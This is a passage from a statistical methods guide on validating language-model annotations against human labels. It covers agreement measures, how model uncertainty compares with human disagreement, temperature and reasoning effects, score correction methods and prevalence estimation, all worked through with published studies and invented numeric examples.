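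People also struggle with this boundary. In *Mawqif-XT* (2026), a set of Arabic tweets labelled for stance, 66% of the disagreements between human annotators were between "none" and either "favor" or "against". *ConStance* (2017), a paper on American election tweets, found in pilot studies that annotators confused neutral tweets with irrelevant ones and gave both the middle of the scale.

In *Beyond Polarization* (2026), four graduate students and a model rated 40 statements as oppose, neutral or support. In 150 of 160 comparisons, the model was at least as close to the consensus of three students as the fourth student was. This is limited evidence that the model's labels match human labels, because an individual is a weak benchmark for predicting a consensus (see the section on baselines), and an answer of "neutral" can never be more than one step off on a three-point scale. Comparing how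 often the model and the students chose each label would be more informative.

### Rare labels and many comparisons

When a label is rare, Krippendorff's alpha can be low despite high agreement, and a single changed label can shift it substantially. In four of the studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of labels were positive, and the coders agreed on more than 85% of texts even though alpha was below 0.45. To see how much one label can matter, suppose two coders each mark four of 100 texts as positive and agree on three of them, which gives an alpha of 0.74. If one coder changes "yes" to "no" on one of those three texts, alpha falls to 0.56.

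Rare labels score poorly on consistency partly because of how consistency is calculated. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) had a model label the same texts repeatedly and found a correlation of 0.80 between how common a label was and how consistently the model used it. It measured consistency with positive specific agreement, which counts only items that got the label at least once. If two runs disagree about a label on 2% of all items, this measure is 0.98 when each run uses the label on half the items and 0.50 when each uses it on 2% of them.

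Comparing many labels also produces false alarms. With 12 labels and no real differences, the chance that at least one 95% interval excludes zero is about 46% if the labels are independent. The GoEmotions profile described earlier, with 28 labels and four models, has 112 comparisons, so five or six would look significant by chance. Researchers can use stricter intervals or, as Tai and Li did, find suspicious labels in one sample and check them in a fresh one.

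Their results also suggest that the first sample can be small. When they repeatedly cut theirs to 20 texts per label, "other" still had the lowest score among the violence labels in 96% of 200 draws. Twenty texts are enough to identify a badly handled label but too few to measure the problem precisely, since an observed recall of 50% on 20 texts has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points.

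### Several labels per item, and categories that merge

If a model can name several labels per item, the ratio of its label counts to human counts can be high simply because it names more labels overall. For example, if the model names 1.5 labels per item and people name one, a ratio of 1.5 for "anger" only matches the overall difference. Dividing each ratio by 1.5 corrects for this, so a result above 1 means that the model overuses that particular label.

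The examples in the prompt can change that habit. Reading the model's probabilities instead of its written labels doesn't avoid the problem. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* shows that Llama 3 models tend to settle on one label at a time and suppress the rest. On one emotion dataset, the label with the second-highest probability when a model wrote its first label did not come next in 48% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label avoids this dependence between labels, but can itself change the results. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer*, separate questions raised a small Gemma model's F1 for "neutral" from 0.733 to 0.783 and lowered it for "positive" from 0.885 to 0.865.

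Merging similar categories can hide errors between them. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) compared four models' labels with human labels on 7,067 sentences of mathematical reasoning. Most confusions were between neighbouring activities, such as analysing a problem and carrying out a step. Merging those two labels would raise agreement without any change in the models.

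*Attribution Gaps in Zero-Training LLM+OVOD Pipelines* (2026) reports such a merger. Model judges decided whether a name for an object in an image was a synonym of the annotated category, a more specific term or a different object. The main judge's agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, below the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance. After they merged synonyms with more specific terms, three judges scored between 0.65 and 0.80 on a subset of the names. The paper labels the merger as an analysis chosen after the fact. It is reasonable for checking only whether a name refers to the right object, but the labels don't support work that needs to separate synonyms from more specific terms.

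### Profiles for groups of items and annotators

A label can have a ratio of 1 overall and still distort a comparison between groups. If 20% of comments on each of two equally large platforms are hateful, and a model's ratio is 1.3 on one and 0.7 on the other, the model will label 26% of comments on the first and 14% on the second as hateful. The overall rate is still 20%, but the labels now show a 12-point difference between platforms that doesn't exist. A team that plans to compare platforms, years or political parties should therefore compute the profile separately for each group.

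Wang and Li simulated this kind of error with a model whose top label matched the likeliest human label on about 80% of items. When its errors were random, estimates of how labels varied with the items' characteristics were typically off by 0.7 percentage points. When the errors leaned in opposite directions in two groups of items, they were off by 7.4 points. (Both figures use the model's full probabilities, without any correction from human labels.)

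*Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) examined whether the sentiment of real news articles towards a topic affected how left- or right-wing the articles seemed. On the partisan topics where human and model labels all showed a significant effect, they agreed on its direction. On a group of topics about elections, the model labels showed an effect that the human labels did not. The paper suggests that the models were responding to surface cues in election coverage. A researcher who validated the labels only on the partisan topics would have missed this mismatch.

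The same profile is worth computing for each human annotator against the others. One of the three people who rated political answers for *Framing the Narrative* (2026) seemed to default to "neutral" whenever an answer hedged or avoided taking a position. If individual annotators' ratios for "neutral" run from 0.6 to 1.5, a model's ratio of 1.4 is within the human range, but the model would still shift the overall share of "neutral" labels if it labelled the whole corpus. If annotators belong to groups that may read the texts differently, separate human rates for each group show which group's use of a label is closest to the model's. Each group has fewer labels than the full set, so the minimum count should apply within each group.

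## Checking whether model uncertainty follows human disagreement

A model can be as uncertain as people on average but unsure about different items. Suppose ten people judge whether each of four comments is hateful, and a model answers the same question ten times per comment.

| Comment | People who said "hateful" | Human entropy (bits) | Model answers of "hateful" | Model entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
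| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1.00 |
| B | 9 | 0.47 | 7 | 0.88 |
| C | 7 | 0.88 | 9 | 0.47 |
| D | 5 | 1.00 | 10 | 0 |

Mean entropy is 0.59 bits for both the model and the human labels. But the model gives even odds on comment A, which everyone calls hateful, and puts all its probability on one label for comment D, which splits people in half, so the correlation between model and human entropy is −1. A moderator who reviewed only the comments with the highest model entropy would start with A and might never reach D. The model also does worse than a constant forecast of 78% "hateful" for every comment, which has an average total variation distance of 0.175, compared with the model's 0.35.

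### What each measure leaves out

Expected calibration error, a common check on model uncertainty, is a poor way to test whether that uncertainty follows human disagreement. It tests whether a model that is 80% sure is right 80% of the time, and counts only the majority label as right. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) tried it on inference items that each had 100 human labels in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. A predictor that returned the exact human shares had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of a fine-tuned RoBERTa. That predictor always favours the majority label, so it is always scored as right, but its confidence is below 100% when people disagree, so it counts as underconfident.

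Baan and colleagues propose instead comparing the model's probabilities for each item with the share of people who chose each label. Their entropy gap is the model's entropy minus the human entropy. Positive and negative gaps can cancel, as in the four-comment example, so the researchers average the absolute gaps, which gives 0.71 bits in that example.

The entropy gap and the entropy correlation don't depend on which labels are in dispute. If people are evenly split between "against" and "neutral" on a tweet, and a model is evenly split between "favor" and "neutral", the entropy gap is 0 but the total variation distance is 0.5. *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions* (Pavlovic and Poesio, 2024) gives real examples of texts on which GPT-3.5 and the annotators had the same entropy but very different shares for each label.

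Total variation distance detects this fault, but a large distance could mean that the model is too certain, too divided, or divided between the wrong labels. Total variation is half the Manhattan distance, so when the human shares come from a small panel, it gives better scores to forecasts that understate the minority. It is therefore not a proper scoring rule in that case, although Baan and colleagues describe it as one. They also report the share of items on which the model and people rank all the labels in the same order, a measure that doesn't depend on how strongly either favours one label over another.

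For yes-or-no labels, Ni and colleagues use variance correlation, the Pearson correlation between human and model variances across items. If a share p of people say "yes", the variance of their labels is p(1 − p). They also report average distance and show why both measures are needed. Suppose 33% of people say "yes" to one item and 40% to another, which makes the second item more disputed. A model that predicts 40% and 33% is off by only 7 points on average, but it ranks the wrong item as more disputed. Predictions of 15% and 40% rank the items correctly, even though their average error is 9 points. Correlation can miss errors in the amount of uncertainty. A model whose entropy was always a tenth of the human entropy would still have a perfect entropy correlation.

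Small panels also limit how high these correlations can go. With n annotators per item, a model that knew every true "yes" rate would have a variance correlation of

(1 − 1/n) × √(V / Vₙ)

where V is the variance across items of the true p(1 − p), and Vₙ is the same quantity computed from the panels' votes. If the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, this comes to 0.45 with three annotators, 0.60 with five, 0.76 with ten and 0.97 with 100. A correlation of 0.3 against panels of five is therefore better than it looks.

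### Distance by level of disagreement

Another check is to group the items by human entropy and compute the average distance in each group. On yes-or-no items, a model that is always certain of the majority label has a total variation distance of 0 when people are unanimous and 0.5 when they split evenly. For a model that always answers 50–50, these values are reversed. So a distance that rises with human disagreement suggests the model is too certain, and one that falls suggests it is hedging.

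Sorting comments by how much a small panel disagrees about them can make a good model look underconfident. If 30% of people would call a comment hateful, five annotators will be unanimous about it 17% of the time, and a correct forecast of 30% will then look too uncertain. A team can avoid this by using half of each panel's labels to sort the comments and the other half to score the model.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used 1,000 inference items, each labelled by 100 people, a panel large enough for this problem to matter little. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each labelled every item once at a temperature of 0. The total variation distance between the models' vote shares and the human label shares averaged 0.192 on the least disputed third of the items, 0.261 on the middle third and 0.345 on the most disputed third.

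Kohli interprets this as the models collapsing onto a single label where people are divided, which is the opposite of hedging. The study's vote counts support a milder version. The nine models were unanimous on only 319 of the 1,000 items, and their vote counts give a mean entropy of 0.58 bits. *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports how far a uniform guess was from the human shares on 341 items from the same dataset, which implies a higher mean entropy for people, about 1.06 bits. A sample of only nine votes somewhat understates entropy, so nine people would average roughly 0.9 bits. The models clearly agreed with each other too much, but they usually didn't collapse onto one label.

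Chance also accounts for some of the rise in distance. Nine people drawn at random would have an average distance of 0.08 from the true shares on an item that splits people 90 to 10, and 0.18 on one that splits them 50, 30 and 20. Kohli doesn't report how nine people would have scored, so it's unclear how much of the rise is specific to models.

The "two effective votes" of the title come from a formula for correlated votes. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of φ, they carry as much information as

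k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. An error here means differing from the human majority. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so nine votes were worth 2.18. Ten human labels, by the same method, were worth 5.79. Combining models from different companies therefore reproduces much less human variation than the number of models suggests.

The nine models tended to disagree more on items that divided people, with a rank correlation of 0.30 between model disagreement and human entropy. When all nine agreed, their answer matched the human majority on 90.9% of items, compared with 63.1% when they didn't. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* also reports that its 13 models disagreed with one another more on texts that divided the human coders. On the 51 items where all nine models agreed on an answer that differed from the human majority's, an average of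 35% of people had chosen the models' answer.

These votes show how much models differ from each other, which may not match how uncertain any one of them is. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, sampled each model repeatedly. Between 25 and 30 people rated, from 0 to 100, how likely one event was, given another, such as heavy traffic after a highway accident. Eight reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each of the 210 items 30 times. Gemini 3's ratings varied less than the human ratings on every item, and the other models' ratings varied less on almost every item. All eight models' ratings were furthest from the human ratings on items without a consensus.

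A second group of people, who rated 30 of the items again, showed no such pattern, which rules out ordinary human variation as the explanation. But the Wasserstein distance still combines two faults, varying too little and missing the typical human rating. If human ratings are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, a model that always gave the exact human average would still have a distance of about 16 points. The models also tended to avoid the middle of the scale, where people disagreed most, so they often missed the typical rating as well.

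### Whether reasoning helps

Ni and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering brings models' forecasts closer to human disagreement. The models, all now dated, forecast what percentage of annotators would choose each label for hate speech, preferences between chatbot answers, and the three emotion judgments from GoEmotions. The study compared ordinary chat models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, against DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length on problems with checkable answers.

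Each task had a random sample of 1,000 items and a set of 200 disputed items, where between a third and a half of the annotators were in the minority. The table averages the published results for prompts without examples over the five tasks and five model sizes. Distance is the gap between the forecast and actual "yes" shares.

| Forecaster | Variance correlation, random sample | Distance, random sample | Distance, disputed items |
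|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model answering directly | 0.224 | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| Chat model reasoning step by step | 0.235 | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| Reasoning-trained model | 0.240 | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| Constant 50% | undefined | not reported | at most 0.167 |

Ni and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning harms the modelling of disagreement. The evidence is strongest on the disputed items, where the reasoning-trained models won only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. On the random sample, they won 62% of comparisons on distance. Ni and colleagues mark this result as statistically significant in their table but write in the text that the models had no significant advantage. The models won 40% on variance correlation, which could be due to chance. Even on the disputed items, in four of the five tasks, the reasoning-trained models did better on average than chat models that answered directly, though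 not when the prompt included examples.

More decisive forecasts would explain most of this pattern. They reduce the error on the many items where people largely agree and increase it where people don't, without changing how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of item. Ni and colleagues examined a sample of 40 items on which the reasoning-trained R1 and its chat counterpart differed. R1 usually treated the guidelines as something everyone would apply in the same way, while the chat model took more account of people's different backgrounds.

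The last row of the table shows why a team shouldn't judge models on disputed items alone. Forecasting 50% for every disputed item can't be off by more than 0.167, so any higher average distance is worse than that constant forecast. ModernBERT, a small fine-tuned model, had the lowest distance on disputed chatbot comparisons, 0.094, compared with 0.180 for the best language model. But on the random sample for the same task, its variance correlation was 0.003. It had apparently learned to forecast a nearly even split without distinguishing which comparisons people would dispute.

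Later work finds that reasoning reduces the average distance between model and human label distributions. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) gave seven open reasoning models items with 100 human labels each, drawn from three inference datasets, and measured the models' label probabilities before and after reasoning. Mean JSD from the human label shares fell in 19 of the 21 model-dataset pairs. On one dataset, it fell for six of the seven models, although five of the seven became worse at picking the majority label.

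The researchers then inserted one model's reasoning into another. On that dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy. It explained only 9% of the variance in JSD, while the model reading the text explained 83% of it. They conclude that reasoning settles the top answer and that the model's prior tendencies mostly determine how it divides the remaining probability. However, JSD varied little, from 0.072 to 0.083 when models followed their own reasoning. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models were more uncertain about the more disputed items, so the lower JSD could come from a better average level of uncertainty.

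Neither study compares a model before and after preference training, so they can't show whether that step makes models too certain.

### How researchers obtain the model's distribution

Ni and colleagues generally got better results by asking a model for percentages than by sampling its answers repeatedly, but Pavlovic and Poesio had found the reverse with GPT-3.5. On tweets about Brexit, the Manhattan distance was 0.72 when they asked for a distribution and about 0.26 when they sampled ten answers. Sampling did better mainly on texts where the annotators all agreed. The two studies used models and prompts too different to say why their results differed.

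Current models' probabilities carry information about human votes. Wang and Li grouped news sentences by the label that GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 or Qwen3-32B thought most likely. Among sentences the model labelled factual, more of the five annotators generally agreed when the model gave that label a higher probability. The same was true for sentences labelled as the writer's opinion, but not for those labelled mixed. Checking within each label is useful because a model could otherwise get a good entropy correlation just by being less certain about one generally disputed label.

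Asking a model for percentages repeatedly also shows a different kind of uncertainty, about how people will split. Ruiz and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B's ten forecasts for an item differed more from one another when they were further from the human shares. They also had the model grade the reasoning behind each of its forecasts, and kept the forecast with the best grade. On sarcasm ratings, this gave a distance of 1.01 from the human shares, compared with 1.00 for a single forecast and 0.91 for the average of all ten. The model's grades were evidently a poor guide to which forecast was accurate.

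Temperature mainly changes how uncertain a model is overall. With two labels, it divides every item's log-odds by the same number. Probabilities of 99%, 95% and 80% at a temperature of 1 become 91%, 81% and 67% at a temperature of 2. Entropy rises for all three items, but their order stays the same, so the entropy correlation can't change. (With more labels, or when a model writes out its reasoning first, the order can shift.)

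Whether a higher temperature reduces the average error then depends on how much people disagree in the dataset. Pavlovic and Poesio's results for sampled answers illustrate this.

| Dataset | Texts with full human agreement | Manhattan distance, temperature near 0 | Manhattan distance, temperature 2 | Mean entropy gap, near 0 | Mean entropy gap, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse in chatbot conversations | 86% | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
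| Offensive tweets about Brexit | 69% | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Offensive tweets on several topics | 42% | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The paper concludes that higher temperatures bring the model closer to people. That holds where people often disagree, but the higher temperature made both measures worse on the dataset with the most agreement.

Baan and colleagues adjusted RoBERTa's temperature after training and cut its calibration error from 0.14 to 0.03. Total variation distance fell only from 0.26 to 0.22, and the share of items with the labels in the right order stayed at 0.62. The model made fewer very bad forecasts, but also fewer nearly perfect ones.

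With three labels, Chen, Wang and colleagues used distance correlation to measure how well model distributions track human ones. It is high when items with very different human distributions also have very different model distributions. As they raised the temperature, the average distance between the model and human distributions fell and then rose. Distance correlation rose only from 0.656 to 0.677 for Llama 3 and from 0.577 to 0.593 for Mixtral as the temperature went from 5 to 20. They applied these unusually high temperatures to the models' raw scores. A uniform guess had a lower KL divergence from the human distributions than Mixtral did (0.364 against 0.434), even though its distance correlation was 0.

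When researchers estimate entropy from a few samples, a higher temperature can still raise the measured correlation. If one model gives a label a 99% probability and another gives it 95%, they will return ten identical answers 90% and 60% of the time, respectively, so ten samples often can't distinguish them. At a temperature of 2, those rates fall to 38% and 13%. This may explain part of the rise in entropy correlation on GoEmotions between temperatures of 0 and 0.3. Taking more samples or using the probabilities themselves would reveal the same differences without changing the temperature.

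### Whether sampling noise can stand for disagreement

These checks can show whether a model's output distribution, estimated by sampling repeated answers, resembles the distribution of human answers. The comparison is possible even though a model's answers differ because of random sampling, while people's differ because they have different experiences, values and readings of the text.

The cause of a model's uncertainty affects how well a good result carries over to new material. A model may be uncertain about a comment because it doesn't know a slang word that every annotator understood. If a validation sample contains little slang, the entropy correlation could be high there and much lower on a forum where slang is common. A researcher who uses model uncertainty to measure how divided the public is therefore needs new human labels whenever the kind of text changes.

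## Correcting a model's labels and choosing what to report

Once people have labelled a sample of items, a team can use those labels to correct the model's labels on the rest. A correction can remove an offset, change the spread of the scores or bring the share of items given each label closer to the human share, but it usually can't make the model better at telling items apart.

### What a correction can fix

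Most corrections convert each model score to a new score, so two comments that the model scored 3.2 get the same corrected score even if people found one far more hostile.

Pearson's correlation between model and human scores stays the same under a linear correction that replaces each model score m with a + b·m, where b is positive. Adding a shifts the model's scores and their average equally, so it does not affect the correlation. Multiplying by b scales both the covariance with the human scores and the standard deviation of the model's scores by b, so b cancels when the covariance is divided by the standard deviation. Rank correlation also stays the same under any correction that keeps the scores in order, unless it creates ties.

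In *Quantiles, Not Points*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) tested 17 correction methods on five sets of ratings from 1 to 5. The median rank correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, even though some of the methods could reorder items.

A correction can still raise Pearson's correlation if it straightens a curved relationship between model and human scores. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, built an artificial judge with such a curve and used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones. A linear correction cut the mean absolute error from 0.738 to 0.356 but left the correlation at 0.896. A small neural network fitted on 1,500 items raised the correlation to 0.922. A correction can also improve the ranking if it uses more than the model's score. In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), including the length of each answer in the correction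 helped, because model judges often favour long answers whatever their quality.

Sometimes the text doesn't contain the information needed to predict the human label. Hong, Potteiger and Zapata (2026), in *The signal is the ceiling*, had GPT-4.1 read about 10,000 baseball fans' comments on a game and predict how each fan had rated the experience from 0 to 10. With the better of two prompts, the predictions were off by 1.22 points on average, and their mean was 0.83 points too low. Adding 0.83 to every prediction would correct the mean, but the published error counts imply that this would remove at most about a fifth of the squared error. One fan described an exciting win and a "VERY unpleasant experience" with a vendor. The fan gave a rating of 8, and the model predicted 4. The comment doesn't show how much the problem with the vendor mattered to that fan.

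### Correcting ratings

Suppose three people rated each of 300 randomly chosen comments for hostility from 1 to 5. The three ratings for each comment are averaged, and these averages have a mean of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The model's scores have a mean of 2.7 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and their correlation with the human averages is 0.70.

The simplest correction is a mean offset, which subtracts 0.3 from every score. Linear equating, a method from educational testing, also stretches the scores until their standard deviation matches the human one:

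corrected = 2.4 + (1.0 / 0.6) × (m − 2.7)

Least-squares regression multiplies the stretch by the correlation:

corrected = 2.4 + 0.70 × (1.0 / 0.6) × (m − 2.7)

| Correction | New score for a comment at 3.9 | Spread ratio | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Mean offset | 3.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Linear equating | 4.4 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Least squares | 3.8 | 0.70 | 0.51 |

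As with Models A and B earlier, least squares has the lowest error because it leaves the scores less spread out than the human scores. Linear equating restores the human spread, but this raises the error almost to what it was before the offset was removed.

Isotonic regression drops the straight-line assumption. Suppose the comments that a model rated 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have average human ratings of 1.4, 2.6, 2.2, 3.5 and 4.1. The averages for 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so the method pools those two groups and, if they are equally large, gives both a 2.4. The corrected scores never fall as the model's rating rises, and their average equals the sample's human average. Because each corrected score is an average of human ratings, isotonic regression narrows the spread much as least squares does. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used about 300 expert scores to correct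 three model judges that were stricter than the experts. The correction removed the offset and compressed the scores. The paper attributes the compression to the scale's ceiling of 5, but averaging probably contributed too.

Equipercentile matching, also called quantile matching, replaces the model's score at each percentile with the human score at the same percentile. This preserves the order of the scores, so a low score cannot end up above a high one after correction, contrary to Morandi's warning. The method's weakness, which linear equating shares, is that it gives the corrected scores the full spread of the human scores, however weakly the model's scores correlate with them.

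### What corrections did for essay scores

Sunkavalli tried these corrections on the Brazilian exam essays from the earlier audit, which were scored from 0 to 1,000. Each of 200 random splits used 100 essays to fit the corrections and 400 others to test them. The first column gives the root mean squared error, averaged over the 12 models. The other two give outcomes as shares of all essays, using a pass mark of 600 and scores from Amazon's Nova Lite, a cheap and very strict model.

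| Correction | Error in points | Wrongly failed | Wrongly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 190.7 | 56% | 1% |
| Mean offset | 160.4 | 10% | 16% |
| "Linear equating" | 154.2 | 10% | 16% |
| Equipercentile matching | 177.5 | 14% | 14% |

The trade-off between error and spread is enough to explain the poor result for equipercentile matching, which Sunkavalli attributes to overfitting. The study's figures imply a human standard deviation of about 180 points, and the models' correlations with the human scores average about 0.515. From these values, the formulas predict an error of 154 for least squares and 177 for any method that matches the human spread. The study's "linear equating" therefore behaves like regression.

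Giving every essay the human average score would produce an error of about 180. The uncorrected scores had a larger average error than this, and equipercentile matching had one only slightly smaller. But equipercentile matching gets the overall pass rate right, because it wrongly passes about as many essays as it wrongly fails, whereas the offset and linear corrections pass about 6% too many essays. All three corrections still give the wrong pass/fail result for at least a quarter of the essays.

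Subasic and colleagues favour quantile matching, the method they propose. Its median MAE was 0.53, within 0.01 of the best of the 17. Their choice of metric may explain much of the difference. They scored whole-number ratings by absolute error, and a regression that predicts 3.7 misses every whole number by at least 0.3. Quantile matching returns whole numbers, and 55% of them matched the human rating exactly. It also had the smallest distance between the distributions of corrected and human scores, but shuffling the corrected scores among the items would not change that distance.

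Estimating an offset takes few labels. Sunkavalli's offset correction reduced the error to 167 with 10 essays and to 162 with 30. Estimating a slope as well takes more labels. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), linear rescaling had no reliable benefit with fewer than about 40 human-rated items. Morandi's linear correction gained nothing from labels beyond the first 100.

Each new version of a model needs its own correction. Correcting Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 separately, on 100 essays each, removed the 133-point drop between them on average and left a single project's result within about 13 points of the truth. To detect such a change, a team can score the same 20 essays with both versions. In Sunkavalli's simulations, that check caught each of the four larger version shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, took about 100 essays.

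### What corrections did for emotion labels

Inoshita and colleagues tested three corrections on their GoEmotions results. They fitted each one on four fifths of the 2,000 texts, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until every text had been in the test set.

Temperature scaling raises each label's share to the power 1/T, with the same T for every text, and rescales the results to add up to 1. This never changes the order of the labels within a text. Bias correction adjusts each label separately. If the model uses "neutral" 16 percentage points too often, the method subtracts 0.16 from the share of "neutral" on every text and rescales. Isotonic regression fits a separate step function for each label, one that never decreases, to map the model's share to the human share.

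| Mean JSD | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Bias correction | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.546 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.562 | 0.559 | 0.518 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.572 | 0.518 | 0.500 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.449 | 0.487 | 0.471 |

Isotonic regression cut JSD by 12% to 14% for three of the models but raised it for Qwen3-8B. Inoshita and colleagues attribute the exception to Qwen3-8B's already balanced use of labels, and recommend the method for all models with systematic biases. That advice is hard to apply because Qwen3-8B also has a systematic bias. It overuses "neutral", and its error on that label is larger than any other model's.

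The damage from bias correction probably comes from adding labels to texts the model had already labelled well. Qwen3-8B underuses 17 of the 28 labels, by a total of about 19 points, and the correction adds those 19 points to every text. Suppose every person labelled a comment "anger", and the model did too in all its answers. After correction, the share of "anger" drops to about 84% and the JSD rises from 0 to about 0.09. For the other three models, the benefit of removing unneeded labels seems to outweigh this damage.

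Isotonic regression has a similar side effect. If people sometimes chose a label on texts where the model never named it, the correction gives that label a small share. These small shares are averages, which squared error favours, whereas JSD favours more lopsided forecasts. Qwen3-8B's higher JSD is therefore weak evidence that its corrected labels are worse. Computing the squared error on the same texts would help to show whether they are.

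With the best correction for each model, Qwen3-8B's lead over GPT-5.4-mini shrinks from 0.105 to 0.042. A team that plans to correct its labels should compare the candidate models after correction.

### Estimating how common a label is

A researcher who only wants to know what share of 40,000 comments is hateful doesn't have to correct any individual label. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a method that epidemiologists use for imperfect screening tests. It needs the model's sensitivity, the share of hateful comments that it flags, and its specificity, the share of harmless comments that it leaves unflagged. If θ is the true share of hateful comments, the model will flag a share of

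p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose people label 500 random comments and find 100 hateful. The model flags 80 of those 100 and 40 of the other 400, so its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity is 0.90. It flags 24% of the full set of 40,000 comments. The corrected share of hateful comments is (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.70, or 20%.

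The correction is accurate but imprecise, because uncertainty about the two error rates gives the 20% a margin of about 4.1 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone also put the share at 20%, with a margin of only 3.5 points, so the researcher would have done better to ignore the model. If the model's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.95, the corrected estimate's margin would fall to about 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues work out the condition a model must meet for the correction ever to beat the human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. None of the seven models they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, met the condition.

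Another method combines the two sources by adding the average difference between human and model labels in the sample, −4 points here, to the model's 24%. The result is again 20%, with a margin of about 3.0 points, the smallest of the three for this model. This method requires the labelled comments to be a random sample of the ones under study, but the screening-test correction still works if the sample contains extra hateful comments, as long as the model's error rates within each group stay the same.

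With more than two labels, the full confusion matrix replaces sensitivity and specificity, and inverting it recovers the share of each human label. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that graded 1,000 papers on a six-grade scale and favoured the middle grades. It gave 312 papers a "weak accept" on average, when 250 deserved one. The correction brought the estimate to 265 but raised its standard error from about 2 papers to 12. The correction improves only the totals, because it doesn't identify which papers the judge misgraded.

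All these corrections depend on stable error rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that a model may make more mistakes on risky or widely seen posts, in which case error rates from a convenient sample will be misleading. Comparisons between groups are especially easy to get wrong. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), an automatic scorer measured a gap of 11.3 points between two groups. Correcting each group separately reduced the gap to 3.2 points, but it was 7.0 points according to the reference labels, which came from another language model.

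A model's labels are hard to correct when it misses most cases. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that caught about a fifth of the types of defect in automated customer conversations. If such a judge flagged 10% of conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on its specificity. On one dataset the judge flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true rate. Very low rates are hard to correct even when the model is good. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of review comments made similar points, with a specificity of 0.968. Whenever it called fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the corrected share came out negative, and the researchers set it to zero.

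### Matching the evidence to the use

| Use | Deciding metric | Failure that rules the model out |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating an item's average score | Squared error after correction, on items not used to fit it | No clear improvement on the best constant |
| Estimating label shares | Margin of error of the corrected share | A margin no smaller than human labels alone would give, or error rates that differ between the groups to be compared |
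| Ranking items | Rank correlation with human averages | A correlation that vanishes within each topic or source |
| Finding extreme cases | Share of the human-rated extremes among the top-scored items that people have time to review | Most of the extremes lie outside that list |
| Standing in for a varied panel | Distance from human label distributions, next to a second panel's | Model uncertainty unrelated to human disagreement |

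The failure listed for ranking is easy to overlook. If political comments are more hostile than gardening comments, a model that only recognises the topic can reach a respectable correlation across the whole forum, even though it would be useless for ranking the political comments by hostility.

Morandi suggests giving up on a judge when the slope that predicts human scores from its scores is below about 0.3. Correlation is a safer guide, because the slope is the correlation divided by the ratio of the judge's spread to the human spread. A judge that correlates with people at 0.9 but spreads its scores four times as widely has a slope of 0.23. The cutoff would reject it, even though a linear correction would fix its scores almost completely.

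### A completed report

In the invented example of the hostility model from the section on ratings, 300 random comments have three human ratings each. Another 30 random comments each have ratings from 20 people and 20 ratings from the model.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, uncorrected | 0.61 | 0.51 to 0.71 |
| Squared error, least-squares correction | 0.51 | 0.43 to 0.59 |
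| Squared error, human average for every comment | 1.00 | 0.84 to 1.16 |
| Squared error, model's scores shuffled | 1.45 | |
| Squared error, second panel of three people | 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.47 |
| Average signed error | +0.30 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.75 |
| Spread ratio | 0.60 | 0.55 to 0.65 |
| Calibration slope | 0.42 | 0.37 to 0.47 |
| Comments people rated 4 or higher that are among the model's top 30 | 9 of 16 | 33% to 77% |
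| Mean JSD on the 30 comments | 0.30 | 0.25 to 0.35 |
| Mean JSD, overall human shares for every comment | 0.20 | |
| Mean JSD, second panel of ten people | 0.08 | |
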